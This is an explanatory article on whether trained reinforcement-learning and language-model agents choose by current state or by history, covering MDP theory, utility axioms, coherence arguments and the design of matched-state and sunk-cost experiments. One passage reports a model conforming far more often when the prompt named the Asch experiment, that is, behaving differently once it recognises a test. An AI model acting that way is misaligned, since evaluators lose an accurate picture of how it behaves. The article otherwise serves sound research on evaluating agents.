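# Do trained AI agents act on preferences over states or over histories? The evidence from reinforcement learning and language models

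## What is the difference between preferring states and preferring histories?

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that observes its surroundings and chooses actions. Some agents are trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program adjusts its behaviour to collect more of a numerical reward. Others are language models, programs that continue text, which developers connect to tools such as browsers and file systems. Researchers often describe the choices of both in terms of preferences, which can be state-based or history-dependent. An agent with state-based preferences chooses according to the current state and the states that could follow it, while an agent with history-dependent preferences also considers how the current state came about.

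Suppose two delivery robots each make the same trip through an office building twice, once by the north corridor and once by the south corridor. On both trips, each robot reaches the same junction with the same parcel, battery charge and time on the clock, and can continue by lift or by ramp. Robot A takes the lift both times. Robot B takes the lift after the north corridor and the ramp after the south one. Only Robot B's choice depends on its earlier route. That alone does not show that Robot B prefers anything about its past, and much of the difficulty lies in inferring preferences from behaviour.

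### States, histories and policies

A state describes the present situation, including everything that affects future outcomes. For the robots, it covers the junction, the parcel, the charge and the time. A history, or trajectory, is the sequence of states, observations and actions up to now, or over a whole episode (one complete run of a task). A policy is the rule, learned or written, that the agent uses to pick actions.

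The standard model that connects these is the Markov decision process, or MDP. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) defines an MDP as a set of states, a set of actions, a starting distribution, transition probabilities P(s, a, s′), and a reward r(s, a, s′) for taking action a in state s and landing in s′. "Markov" means that the current state and action determine the probabilities of the next state. A reward of this form is also Markovian, since it depends only on the latest step. A reward that Robot B received for using the ramp only if it had come through the south corridor would be non-Markovian. Engineers sometimes write such rewards as reward machines, which are small automata that keep track of the relevant past events.

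The agent's aim in this model is to maximise its expected discounted return:

R(π) = E[ r(s₀, a₀, s₁) + γ r(s₁, a₁, s₂) + γ² r(s₂, a₂, s₃) + … ]

Here π is the policy and γ, which is at least 0 and less than 1, makes later rewards count for less. In general, a policy's choice of action can depend on the entire history so far. Grand-Clément calls a policy Markovian if it depends only on the current state and the time step, and stationary if it depends only on the current state. At the junction, Robot A's behaviour is stationary and Robot B's is history-dependent.

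### Utility over states and utility over trajectories

A utility function gives each outcome a number, and an agent that maximises expected utility picks the option whose possible outcomes have the highest average utility, weighted by probability. The theory leaves open whether an outcome is a state, meaning a snapshot of the world at one moment, or a history (also called a trajectory), meaning the whole course of events. Some goals can only be expressed as preferences over histories. In *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019), the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo gives the example of wanting to write a book that at least one person reads every year for a thousand years. A snapshot of any single year might not contain enough information to tell whether the goal was achieved.

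Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, express the distinction as an axiom. They start from von Neumann and Morgenstern's four conditions for rational preference under risk: the agent can compare any two options, its ranking has no cycles, small changes in probability produce no sudden jumps in value, and mixing the same third option into both sides of a comparison doesn't change which side the agent prefers. In their running example, which resembles the robots' trip, an agent passes through one of two intermediate states, arrives at a common state, and chooses between two endings. The four conditions allow the agent to prefer one ending after the first route and the other after the second, in which case it must remember its route to know which ending it prefers.

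The further axiom, memorylessness, rules this out. Write τ for a trajectory that ends in state s, and L and M for two gambles over what happens from s onwards. Then

τ followed by L is at least as good as τ followed by M, if and only if L is at least as good as M.

Memorylessness is the formal version of a state-based preference, and it is weaker than it may look. Robot A can still dislike the south corridor and avoid it whenever it has the choice. Memorylessness only requires that, once the robot is at the junction, the corridor it came through doesn't affect how it ranks lift and ramp. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh prove that under memorylessness the utility of a transition t followed by a trajectory τ has the form u(t·τ) = r(t) + m(t)u(τ), with m(t) positive. The past therefore only multiplies the utility of each future by the same positive number and adds the same constant, which can't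 change their ranking. The ordinary sum of rewards is the special case in which m(t) always equals 1, and it requires a stronger axiom.

Path-obliviousness is an even stricter condition, which requires all routes between the same two states to be equally good. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh use chess as an example where only the final result matters, and gymnastics as one where how you get there matters. A gymnast's preferences can still be state-based in the sense used here. If the judges add up points move by move, the points already won do not change which remaining moves are best.

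An agent that maximises reward could have either kind of preference. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) treats goals as preferences over histories. If these preferences meet the four classical conditions, one can always define the reward for the latest experience as the amount it adds to the utility of the history so far, but that reward may depend on everything that came before. To get a Markovian reward, the paper adds a fifth condition. Putting the same experience in front of two possible histories must multiply the difference in their values by a factor that depends only on that experience.

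### When an optimal policy can ignore the past

With a Markovian reward, looking back brings no gain. Grand-Clément proves that every discounted MDP with finitely many states and actions has a stationary, deterministic policy that is optimal from every starting state at once. The proof runs through the Bellman equation, which defines the best achievable value v(s) of each state:

v(s) = maxₐ Σₛ′ P(s, a, s′) [ r(s, a, s′) + γ v(s′) ]

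The equation has exactly one solution, because applying its right-hand side to any two guesses at v shrinks the largest gap between them to at most γ times its size. Now consider a policy that can depend on the full history, and suppose that at a history ending in s it acts once and then receives v of the next state. Its expected return is an average, over the actions it might take, of quantities whose maximum is v(s), so it cannot exceed v(s). By the same argument, the bound holds if the policy acts for n steps before receiving v. That final v has weight γⁿ, which goes to zero as n grows, so no policy that uses the history has a higher expected return than the policy that takes a maximising action in each state.

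The theorem guarantees that one such policy exists, but others may do equally well. If the lift and the ramp are equally good, Robot B's policy is also optimal, because it can break the tie by any rule, including one that depends on the past. Grand-Clément also points out that a policy can be optimal from a given start and still act badly in states it never reaches. This matters for experiments because a test may put a trained agent in a state where training never gave it a reason to choose well. The theorem is also about optimal policies, and a trained network's policy may not be optimal.

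When the horizon is finite, the best action can depend on the time remaining as well as the agent's location. A long detour may be worthwhile with ten steps left but not with one. *On Lower Bounds for Regret in Reinforcement Learning* (2016) handles this by adding the time step to the state, which makes the problem an ordinary MDP again. In *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (2017), an agent without access to the remaining time cannot distinguish situations that differ in what is still possible. An experimenter who ignores the time remaining could mistake an agent's sensible response to it for a preference about the past.

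The result can also fail when there are infinitely many states. *On the existence of optimal stationary policies for average Markov decision processes* (2020) gives an example in which the agent maximises its long-run average reward. In state i, it can stay and collect 1 − 1/i, or move up to the next state and collect nothing. Under a stationary deterministic policy, the agent either ends up staying in one state for ever and averages less than 1, or keeps moving up and averages 0. It can average 1 by staying i times in each state i before moving on, but to do this it must count its visits, so its choices depend on its history even though the reward depends only on the current state and action.

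For trained agents, the most important limit is partial observability, where the agent receives observations instead of the state itself. In a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, memory can improve the agent's decisions. *Geometry and Determinism of Optimal Stationary Control* (2015) notes that a policy that uses only the current observation cannot in general achieve the best value in every underlying state at once. The agent needs its past only to compute its belief state, the probabilities it should assign to the hidden facts given all it has observed. *Large Language Models for Sequential Decision-Making* (2026) defines the new belief as a function of the old belief, the last action and the new observation, combined by Bayes' rule. Suppose a sign in the north corridor reports whether the lift or the ramp is out of order, and is right four times in five. A robot that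 starts with even odds and reads that the ramp is broken should now assign a probability of 0.8 to a broken ramp, and can then forget the sign as long as it remembers that probability.

### Why some history-based goal always fits

Any deterministic policy maximises some utility function over histories. One such function gives the agent 1 whenever it takes the action that its policy prescribes for the history so far, and 0 otherwise. The policy then earns the maximum at every step. Even a robot that lies on the floor and twitches counts as a utility maximiser in this sense. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, used this construction to argue that expected-utility theory alone does not imply goal-directed behaviour. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) likewise notes that, whatever an agent did, it could have a utility function that rates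 that exact history above all others.

Ngo uses the example of a traveller to show how this distinction affects the idea of consistent choice. The traveller pays $50 to go from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 more to reach Berkeley, and another $50 to return to San Francisco. If the traveller has preferences over states and could have stayed put, the $150 was spent for nothing, which is the kind of loss a money pump exploits. If the preferences are over trajectories, the traveller may simply like going round in circles, and no sequence of choices could count as a mistake. But Ngo points out that preferences over states have a similar problem. The traveller who returns is older, perhaps sunburned, and has new memories, so strictly speaking the trip ends in a different state from the one it began in. If states are described in enough detail, preferences over states can also justify the round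 trip. Ngo later added a note withdrawing confidence in the two definitions behind this analysis but standing by its general argument, and the problem with detailed descriptions of states does not depend on the specifics of those definitions.

Preferences over histories can be converted systematically into preferences over states. In *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes*, Haskell (2026) starts with preferences that may depend on the whole past and constructs the smallest memory that must be added to the physical state. Two histories share an entry in this memory if they end in the same physical state, the agent is indifferent between them under every common plan for the future, and both conditions still hold after any common next step. Robot B's preference, for example, becomes state-based once its state records that it came through the south corridor.

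The question is empirical only if the state description is fixed before anyone sees the choices. If the state is defined as junction, parcel, charge and time, Robot B's switch conflicts with every state-based preference except one that is indifferent between lift and ramp. But Robot A's constancy doesn't rule out a history-dependent preference, which could happen to rank lift above ramp after both corridors. It is also weak evidence of what Robot A wants, because any deterministic memoryless policy is optimal for a reward of +1 for following it and −1 for departing from it, as Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh observe.

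AI Impacts takes roughly the view that such tailor-made goals are possible but unlikely. An entity that trades red balls inconsistently, for anywhere from ten to fifteen blue balls each, seems more likely to settle on a rate of twelve than to acquire a deep wish for the exact sequence of trades it made. This is a fair reason to start with simple descriptions, but it is not based on measurements of any actual agent, and AI Impacts says it is unclear how strong the pressure towards consistency is.

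### Four ways the past can enter a choice

Robot B might switch because of what it learned along the way. For example, a sign in the north corridor might warn of a broken ramp, while the south corridor has no sign. Robot B would then want a quick delivery on both trips, and only its beliefs would differ.

The past can also physically affect the present. If the south corridor has a wet floor, and wet wheels slip on the lift's metal threshold, then the two trips ended in different states, and the experimenter's description left out a difference that affects future outcomes. Haskell's examples include wealth, which past choices increase or reduce and which may change a person's appetite for risk.

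An agent can also have preferences about the past itself. Robot B might prefer a trip that combines the south corridor with the ramp to one that combines it with the lift, even when it knows that nothing later depends on the combination. Such preferences are familiar in people. Ngo credits Shah with the example of a musician who wants to play a great song in its entirety, and who would not be satisfied by playing the final note while falsely believing they had played the rest. Economists model a milder form with a habit stock, a running measure of past consumption that changes how much a person enjoys their present consumption. Haskell shows that, under extra conditions, one can split an agent's memory into a part that affects its beliefs and a part that affects its tastes. Without those conditions, a single memory may affect both in ways that can't be separated.

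Finally, the dependence on history may be a processing error or a habit. A network may carry a leftover signal from the last turn it made, or repeat a pairing that was common in training. Ngo mentions someone who refuses an ice cream and accepts the same offer a second later. Most observers would call that inconsistent, although the person now remembers refusing the first offer. Calling it an error means judging that this difference should not matter to the choice.

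An experimenter can control for information and physical effects by giving the agent the same facts on both routes and checking that the same things can happen afterwards. Telling a preference from an error is harder, because either could cause a single switch at the junction.

### What counts as the state of a language model?

A robot's location at a junction is separate from its memory of how it got there. There is no obvious division between state and history for a language model, because its input at each step is a text that records its history. Researchers have separated the two in several ways.

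*The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) describes how the Chinese company MiniMax trains its own agents. It defines the state as the current content of the context window, the text the model can read at one time: the task instruction, the earlier conversation, tool outputs and other products of the work so far. An action is one complete response, and everything outside the model's text generation belongs to the environment. *Agentic World Modeling for Agent Test-time Scaling without Environment Replica* (2026) gives the example of an agent working in a company's digital workspace. There the state is the workspace itself, possibly millions of files together with service settings and system logs. The model never sees most of this and acts on its history of observations. The survey *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) also defines the agent's policy as a map from histories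 to probabilities of actions.

Another option is to look for the state inside the model. *Sparsity Is Necessary* (2026) lets the agent act on any compressed version of its history, and suggests that this compressed history may approximate a belief state. A language model's internal activations are one candidate for it. *Neuro-Symbolic Synergy for World Modeling* (2026) uses text instead, approximating the belief state with the task description plus as much recent history as fits. This is practical, but a transcript is evidence for a belief rather than the belief itself, so two transcripts can differ in every sentence and still support exactly the same belief.

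The text a language-model agent sees at each step depends on engineering choices. *Agent-R1* (2025), a framework for training these agents, lets the surrounding software append new feedback to the agent's context, or condense or rearrange that context, before the next step. If a summary drops the record of a failed attempt, the model can no longer take that attempt into account, even if it otherwise would have.

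The definition of a state can decide in advance whether an agent's preferences count as preferences over states. Suppose a coding agent reaches the same set of files twice, once directly and once after a long detour that it later undid, and then chooses between two ways of finishing. If the state is the context window, the two situations are different states, and any difference in choice is compatible with state-based preferences. The states would match only if the text were identical, and a model with fixed weights and no other memory would then assign the same probabilities to its actions both times, so the test could never show that history matters. If the state is the files and the remaining options, the two transcripts are different histories of the same state, and the agent's choices can show whether the detour matters. This works only if the experimenter also checks what the model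 could learn from each transcript, since the detour may have shown it which way of finishing is likely to work.

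## Which experiments could tell the two kinds of agent apart?

The most direct experiment is a matched-state test, in which researchers bring an agent to the same state through two different histories and compare what it does next. They could run this test on the coding agent that reached the same files with and without a detour.

### Running a matched-state test

The experimenter fixes the state description before collecting any data. *Learning Compact State Abstractions for LLM Agents* (2026) describes two ways to condense a full history into a state. One treats two histories as the same state if each available action has the same value after both, and the other does so if a given policy picks the same action after both. A matched-state test needs the version based on value. If the experimenter grouped histories by the agent's own choices, any two histories that led to different choices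 would count as different states, so no agent could fail the test.

The experimenter then builds two histories that end in that state. With software, the experimenter can restore a saved situation exactly. *DriftGuard* (2026), a method for detecting harmful drift in the memories of language-model agents, runs both branches of each comparison from the same checkpoint, with the same tool state, environment snapshot and random seed, and changes only one memory between them.

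Robots are harder to reset to an identical state. In *Memory That Changes Action Is Not Memory That Guides It*, Zhang, Xiang and Chen (2026) study a robot that takes a block from one of two trays and must later return it to the same tray. By then both trays are empty, so the robot's cameras show the same scene whichever tray the block came from. The researchers check that the images, joint readings, instructions, controller state and clocks are identical, and they exclude any pair of histories that fails this check, regardless of what the robot did. They then query the fixed policy once with each memory, using the same random draw both times.

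In this task the past should matter, because the block belongs on its original tray. To test whether irrelevant history matters too, Zhang and colleagues add a control in which the robot starts from the same tray but takes one of two detours. The detours involve different movements but update the robot's memory the same number of times and require the same final action. The comparison between detours is the matched-state test. The comparison between trays checks that the robot's memory can affect its choice. If it couldn't, finding no difference between detours would mean little.

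The experimenter also has to decide in advance what counts as a choice. In another of the robot's tasks, swapping memories changed the arm's movements in every pair, but the robot headed for the same tray with either memory. An experimenter who counted any difference in movement as a different choice would have wrongly reported that the choice changed.

For a decision about whether to continue with something, the effect of history is

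Δ = P(continue | history 1) − P(continue | history 2)

A positive Δ means the agent continues more often after history 1. An agent with a state-based preference should have a Δ of zero, unless the options are equally good.

### An example with $10 million already spent

Suppose a project needs another $5 million and will then return $4 million. In history 1 the company has already spent $10 million on it, and in history 2 it has spent nothing. Finishing leaves the company down $11 million instead of $10 million after history 1, and down $1 million instead of nothing after history 2. Finishing is $1 million worse in both cases, so a state-based agent that cares only about money abandons the project after either history, and Δ is zero. The psychologists Arkes and Blumer state the principle in *The Psychology of Sunk Cost* (1985): "sunk costs are irrelevant to current decisions."

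Now suppose an agent also dislikes abandoning a project it has partly paid for, so it values finishing at an extra b million dollars after history 1. Its gain from continuing is then 4 − 5 + b. If b is 2, the agent continues after history 1 and abandons the project after history 2, so Δ is 1. If b is 0.5, it abandons the project after both histories and Δ is zero, even though its preference depends on history.

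The experimenter can detect the weaker preference by varying the remaining cost. After history 2, the agent stops once that cost passes $4 million, and after history 1, it stops once the cost passes $(4 + b) million. The gap between the two cutoffs measures b.

### What past spending can reveal or use up

The example works only if the agent knows the project will return $4 million. If it is unsure, the earlier spending may be evidence of the return. In *Mnemonomics* (Baliga and Ely, 2011), an investor remembers what a project cost to start but forgets what it is worth. The value is 7 or 12, the starting cost is 1 or 6, and the cost to finish is 1 or 10, with each possibility equally likely.

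Suppose the completion cost turns out to be 10. If the investor remembers paying 6 to start, the project must be worth 12, because a project worth 7 could at best have broken even and the investor would not have started it. Completing the project costs 10 and brings in 12, so the investor goes ahead. If the investor remembers paying 1, the project could be worth either amount. Its expected value is 9.5, which is less than the completion cost, so the investor abandons it. Δ is therefore 1 even though the investor cares only about future profit.

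Baliga and Ely show that the bias can also be reversed. If high early costs tend to go with low profits, a forgetful investor may have reason to abandon expensive projects more often, so an experimenter should look for effects in both directions. They also warn that imperfect measurement of a project's value can make a fully rational investor appear to have a sunk-cost bias, because costly projects that someone chose to start tend to be better than the measurement indicates. An experimenter can avoid this problem by telling the agent the project's prospects in both histories and making clear that the earlier spending gives no further information about them.

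Past spending can also leave the agent with less to spend. If the return is changed to $6 million, finishing is worthwhile. But a company that started with $12 million and has spent $10 million can't pay the remaining $5 million, though it could if it had spent nothing. Δ is now −1 solely because of the bank balance. The experimenter can fix this by giving the company the same balance in both histories. For a language-model agent, the scarce resource may be tool calls. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (Xiao and Yu, 2026) gives its agents a history of earlier searches without deducting those searches from the 12 calls they can still make.

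McAfee, Mialon and Mialon (2010), in *Do Sunk Costs Matter?*, add reputation to the good reasons for reacting to past costs. A manager who keeps abandoning projects may find it harder to raise money for the next one. If the agent has reason to think that someone is watching, the experiment needs to have the same observers in both histories.

A language model may also recognise the experiment, since its training data probably describes many famous ones. In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, Bose (2026) ran a version of Solomon Asch's conformity experiment, in which a group unanimously gives an obviously wrong answer before the subject responds. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B never went along with the group when the prompt described a routine task, but did so 83.3% of the time when the prompt named the Asch experiment. A matched-state test on a language model should therefore avoid naming the effect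 under study and use new scenarios alongside any textbook ones.

### Why the experimenter should choose the history

Comparing agents with different histories can mislead when their own choices produced those histories, because the agents may also differ in other ways. In *Apparent sunk cost effect in rational agents*, Ott, Masset and colleagues (2021) responded to experiments in which people, rats and mice that had waited longer for a reward were more likely to keep waiting, even when the time left was the same. They give the example of an economist queuing for coffee. On days when she doesn't want coffee much, a small dip in motivation makes her leave early. If she is still in the queue after a long wait, she probably wanted coffee badly from the start. Long waits therefore predict that she will stay, although the time already spent plays no part in her decision.

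Ott and colleagues solve this by replacing the offer at a random moment with a new one whose remaining wait is unrelated to the original offer. When they tried this on simulated agents, the apparent effect vanished in those that ignored past waiting but appeared in those programmed to respond to it. It is generally useful to run a test first on agents whose rule is known. *Sunk cost sensitivity during change-of-mind decisions* instead uses simulations to measure the selection effect separately from the sunk-cost pattern, a step that random assignment makes unnecessary.

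Comparing ordinary logs of a coding agent's long and short detours would have the same problem. Tasks that lead to long detours are probably harder, and the agent may have good reasons to treat harder tasks differently. Assigning the histories at random avoids this problem.

### Four ways to change the history

Even when the facts and resources match, two histories differ in many ways at once. Four variants of the test narrow down the cause.

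The experimenter can reorder past events. Both histories then contain the same events and the same total cost, so a difference in choice can't come from extra events or a higher cost. Xiao and Yu use this idea with search results. Their agents see the same three documents on the first page in both conditions, and the only change is that the document supporting the right answer and the one supporting the wrong answer swap places. Reordering is a fair test only if the order carries no information. Locking a file and then unlocking it leaves the file unlocked, while the reverse order leaves it locked. The order of search results can also carry information, since a reader might reasonably expect a search engine to put the best result first.

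Replacing the past with neutral material of equal length removes the explanation that any long record would have had the same effect. Xiao and Yu give an agent ten earlier search steps that follow a false trail, and compare this with ten steps through unrelated documents, matched in structure and within 5% in length. The outcome is whether the agent switches to a productive line of search. If p₀, p_N and p_D are the switching rates with no history, the neutral history and the dead-end history, then

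p₀ − p_D = (p₀ − p_N) + (p_N − p_D)

The first bracket is the effect of having any long record, and the second is the effect of what the dead-end record contains. For Qwen3-Next the rates were 100%, 87% and 23.5%, so length accounted for 13 points of the drop and content for 63.5. Content can still affect the rate by changing the model's beliefs, because the dead-end record mentions people and organisations that the neutral one does not, and the model may think they are promising leads.

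Crediting the same past steps to someone else tests whether an agent follows them because of what they contain or because they are its own. Xiao and Yu list identical search steps under two introductions, one beginning "Continuing your session" and the other saying that "a previous assistant" did the work. If an agent sticks to the earlier approach equally under both, loyalty to its own choices can't be the reason. If it sticks only to work described as its own, the content alone can't be the reason, although the model might also trust another assistant's notes less than its own.

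In both versions the model reads about work it never did. Xiao and Yu therefore also ran a version in which the agents did the searching themselves, with the first five searches rigged to favour the dead end. Many runs ended before the agent made an unrigged search, and Qwen3-Next made one in only 12.5% of its runs. The remaining runs are a selected sample and may not be representative.

Finally, the experimenter can erase or edit the agent's memory while leaving the world alone. This rules out the explanation that the past left a physical trace that the state description missed. If choices still differ after every record of the past is gone, the two histories probably did not end in the same state. Clearing the memory once does not make Zhang and colleagues' robot memory-free, because it starts refilling its memory from new observations as soon as it continues.

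Editing the record can show which part of it matters. In *Computation, Not Memory*, Mouseli and Moayedi (2026) gave small language models a file-management task in which background events switch files between locked and unlocked without reporting the new setting. They always kept the log of events in the prompt, but either kept or removed the model's own earlier notes. They also replaced the model's reasoning with an equal length of dots, or with reasoning it had written for a different history.

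In one comparison, the task required the agent to leave locked files alone, and the log contained everything needed to work out which files were locked. A note correctly said that a file was unlocked, and then an event locked it. When Qwen3-8B acted without fresh reasoning, it moved the locked file 31 times in 75 cases if the outdated note was kept, compared with 10 times if it was not. This looks like an error in tracking the state, and it gives no reason to think the model preferred one history to another.

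### What different agents would do

The table shows these tests applied to four simplified agents facing the unfinished project. The belief tracker cares only about future money and uses the past as evidence. The history-dependent maximiser wants to finish projects it has paid for. The habitual repeater copies the actions in its record, and the agent with presentation effects responds to the order, wording or length of its prompt.

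| Test | Belief tracker | History-dependent maximiser | Habitual repeater | Agent with presentation effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different spending, same prospects and funds | No difference | Continues more after spending | Continues more if its record shows more continuing | Differs only if wording, order or length differs |
| High spending made a sign of quality | Continues more after spending | Continues more, for two reasons | No added effect | No added effect |
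| Past events reordered | No difference if order is uninformative | No difference if only the total matters to it | Shifts towards the latest action | Choice may shift |
| Past replaced by neutral text of equal length, same prospects | No difference | Effect of spending disappears | Stops copying the missing actions | Any effect of length remains |
| Same past credited to someone else | No difference if both sources are equally reliable | Effect shrinks if it cares about its own spending | Little change, since the actions are still in the record | Choice may shift with the new wording |
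| Record erased, current facts restated | No difference | Effect disappears | Effect disappears | Any effect of the old record disappears |
| Finishing now requires a new action | No difference | Switches to the new action and finishes | Repeats the old action | No consistent pattern |

The maximiser and the repeater are the hardest to tell apart, and the last test helps most. Suppose an agent has pressed "approve" each quarter to keep a project going, but must now press "transfer" to finish it. A maximiser that prefers the project finished should press "transfer", while a repeater that copies its past actions should press "approve".

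The contrast is less sharp if training has produced a more general habit of finishing whatever the agent has started, because that habit would survive the change of button. The experimenter could then vary the stakes and the setting. A stable cutoff across many kinds of project, like the 4 + b million in the example, would favour describing the agent as having a preference, though it would not show how the network computes its choice.

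### How many trials does the test need?

Small effects need large experiments. Suppose an agent continues 10% of the time after one history and 15% after the other. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference (80% power), with a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is none, the number of independent trials per history is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

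With p₁ = 0.10 and p₂ = 0.15, this comes to roughly 685 trials per arm. With 200 per arm, the chance of detecting the difference drops to about one in three. Detecting a difference between rates of 10% and 20% would need only about 200 per arm, because the required number is roughly inversely proportional to the square of the gap.

The trials also have to be independent, and repeated calls to a language model often are not. If the model always picks its most probable answer, asking the same question 685 times gives the same answer every time. With some randomness the answers vary, but they are still better evidence about that one scenario than about scenarios in general. Suppose each scenario appears in only one arm, the experimenter asks about each one 20 times, and answers to the same scenario have a correlation of 0.5. The required number of calls then rises by a factor of 1 + 19 × 0.5,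 or 10.5, to about 7,200 per arm.

Bose released 41,904 model calls but warns against treating them as independent samples. Zhang and colleagues count each pair of histories as one unit, no matter how many times they query it. Mouseli and Moayedi calculate their margins of error by resampling whole episodes.

Running every scenario in both arms makes better use of the same number of calls, because differences between scenarios then affect both arms equally. Xiao and Yu do this with up to 200 fictional worlds per model and apply McNemar's test, which uses only the worlds where the agent behaved differently under the two histories.

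### What a null result can rule out

An experiment that finds no difference puts an upper limit on the size of the effect. When an agent never continues in 160 trials, Bose's 95% interval for its true rate extends to 2.3%. If the agent never continues after either history, the two true rates could still differ by about two percentage points in either direction. This limit applies only to the models, prompts and histories tested.

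Failing to detect a difference is a much weaker result than showing that any difference is small. To call an effect negligible, Xiao and Yu required its whole 90% interval to fall within a margin of five points, which they chose in advance. In their comparison of own and borrowed work, the estimated difference for Qwen3-Next was eight points, with a 95% interval from 0.3 to 15.6. This result failed their test for a detectable effect, but it was also far from meeting their standard for a negligible one.

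Counting choices can also hide an effect when one option is much better than the other. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues, 2026) tested Jev, a model that returns a probability for each option and selects the most probable. Jev rejected further investment in all 2,000 responses, so Δ was zero. But earlier spending raised the probability it gave to investing by about 5 to 9 percentage points, from 1% or less. Experimenters who can read these probabilities should report them together with the choices. Those who can't should set the remaining cost close to the agent's break-even point, where even a small effect of earlier spending can change the decision.

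## Does an agent with memory track beliefs or care about its past?

A matched-state test only makes sense for an agent whose choices can depend on its past. Many reinforcement-learning agents have a memory, usually to work out what task they are facing. If that is all the memory does, two histories that support the same beliefs should lead to the same choices. Researchers have checked this in tasks simple enough for them to calculate the correct beliefs exactly.

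### How a network learns to adapt within an episode

A recurrent neural network reads its inputs one at a time and carries a list of numbers, its hidden state, from each step to the next. At step t it combines the new input xₜ (such as the latest action and reward) with the previous hidden state sₜ₋₁ to produce an output yₜ and a new hidden state:

yₜ = f(xₜ, sₜ₋₁)  and  sₜ = g(xₜ, sₜ₋₁)

Training adjusts the weights inside f and g. In memory-based meta-learning, each training episode uses a new task drawn at random from a family of tasks. One example is the two-armed bandit, a repeated choice between two slot machines whose payoff rates change from one episode to the next. Neither machine is better in every episode, so training favours weights that make the network try both, store the results in its hidden state, and choose the better one more often. After training, the weights stay fixed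 and any further adaptation takes place in the hidden state.

This procedure pushes the network towards Bayes-optimal behaviour, the best possible behaviour given the range of tasks and what the agent has observed. Consider all the training episodes that begin with the same history h. The payoff rates θ differ between these episodes, and in the long run each value of θ turns up as often as Bayes' rule says it should, with probability p(θ | h). Because the network has received identical inputs in all of these episodes, it gives the same response in all of them, and its training score depends on how well that response does on average. If its job is to assign probabilities q(x) to the next outcome and its penalty is −log q(x), the average penalty is lowest when

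q(x) = ∫ p(x | θ) p(θ | h) dθ

which is the Bayesian prediction. The same averaging applies to choices, where the best policy also takes account of what each pull will teach the agent. Nobody has to program Bayes' rule into the network.

The argument describes a perfectly trained network. *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?* (2026) notes that the match is exact only with unlimited training data and a sufficiently expressive model, so real networks only approximate it. *Bayesian Optimality of In-Context Learning with Selective State Spaces* (2026) proves a similar result for another kind of network with memory, also exact only in the limit.

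A Bayes-optimal agent needs to remember only a sufficient statistic, a summary of the history that keeps all the information the history contains about the unknown quantities. For slot machines with fixed payoff rates, the numbers of wins and losses on each machine are enough. The belief state is also a sufficient statistic, so the delivery robot could forget the sign once it had worked out the odds of a broken ramp. *Context Representation via Action-Free Transformer encoder-decoder for Meta Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a standard model that adds the agent's belief about the task to the state.

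### Two histories that support the same belief

Suppose a machine pays out with a fixed but unknown probability θ, and the agent starts by treating every value of θ from 0 to 1 as equally likely. This uniform prior is the Beta(1,1) distribution. Beta(α, β) has a density proportional to θ^(α−1) (1−θ)^(β−1). Each win adds 1 to α, and each loss adds 1 to β.

One agent sees a win, a loss, a loss and a win. Another sees a loss, a win, a win and a loss. The probabilities of these sequences are

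θ(1−θ)(1−θ)θ = θ²(1−θ)²  and  (1−θ)θθ(1−θ) = θ²(1−θ)²

The two histories are equally likely for every θ, so both agents hold the belief Beta(3,3) and give the next pull a 3/(3+3), or 50%, chance of winning. Suppose each agent has one pull left and can switch to a second machine that it knows pays 55% of the time. An agent that tracks beliefs and wants to win will switch after either history. If the second machine paid exactly 50% of the time, the agent could choose between the machines based on the order of its past wins without lowering its chance of winning.

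Order does matter if the payoff rate drifts. Kuo, Dabney and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation*, use machines that are always in either a good condition, paying 90% of the time, or a bad one, paying 10%. After each step a machine has a 10% chance of changing condition. If b is the probability that the machine is in good condition, Bayes' rule changes it to

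0.9b / [0.9b + 0.1(1−b)] after a win, or 0.1b / [0.1b + 0.9(1−b)] after a loss

and the possible change of condition then turns the result b′ into 0.1 + 0.8b′. Starting from b = 0.5, the two histories give these values:

| History | b after pull 1 | After pull 2 | After pull 3 | After pull 4 | Chance that the next pull wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win, loss, loss, win | 0.82 | 0.37 | 0.15 | 0.59 | 57% |
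| Loss, win, win, loss | 0.18 | 0.63 | 0.85 | 0.41 | 43% |

With the 55% machine available for the last pull, the agent should now stay after the first history and switch after the second. The latest result counts for more because the machine has had less time to change since then.

This makes it easy to misread an agent's behaviour. An agent that learned on drifting machines might wrongly expect fixed machines to drift too. That mistaken belief alone would make it stay after one history and switch after the other, as if it preferred histories that end in a win.

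### Do trained agents behave like belief trackers?

In the first broad test, *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues at DeepMind (2020) trained recurrent networks on 14 families of tasks with known optimal solutions. Ten involved predicting the next observation, such as a coin flip, and four were two-armed bandits. Episodes lasted 20 steps, and the researchers trained ten networks for each family. Over 500 test episodes per family, the networks behaved almost indistinguishably from the optimal agents.

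For the prediction tasks, the researchers compared the probabilities that the network and the optimal agent gave to each outcome. For the bandits, they compared only rewards, because several policies can be optimal. A network that used its past to choose between equally good actions would therefore have received a perfect score. The bandit result is good evidence against history-dependent choices that lose much reward, but it cannot rule out ones that lose no reward.

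Mikulik and colleagues also examined the networks' internal states. In a coin-flip task, the optimal agent's internal state is just its counts of heads and tails. The researchers trained a small network to translate the recurrent network's hidden state into the optimal agent's state, and another to do the reverse. They then checked whether the translated states were accurate, and whether an agent restarted from a translated state still gave the same outputs.

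Translation from the network to the optimal agent worked very well, so the network's hidden state contained the information the optimal agent needs. Translation in the opposite direction worked less well, and in some tasks it noticeably changed the outputs. Mikulik and colleagues suspect that the networks keep unnecessary distinctions. For example, heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads produce the same counts but may leave the network in different hidden states, in which case no translation from the counts can recover both. Training does not specifically reward discarding such harmless differences.

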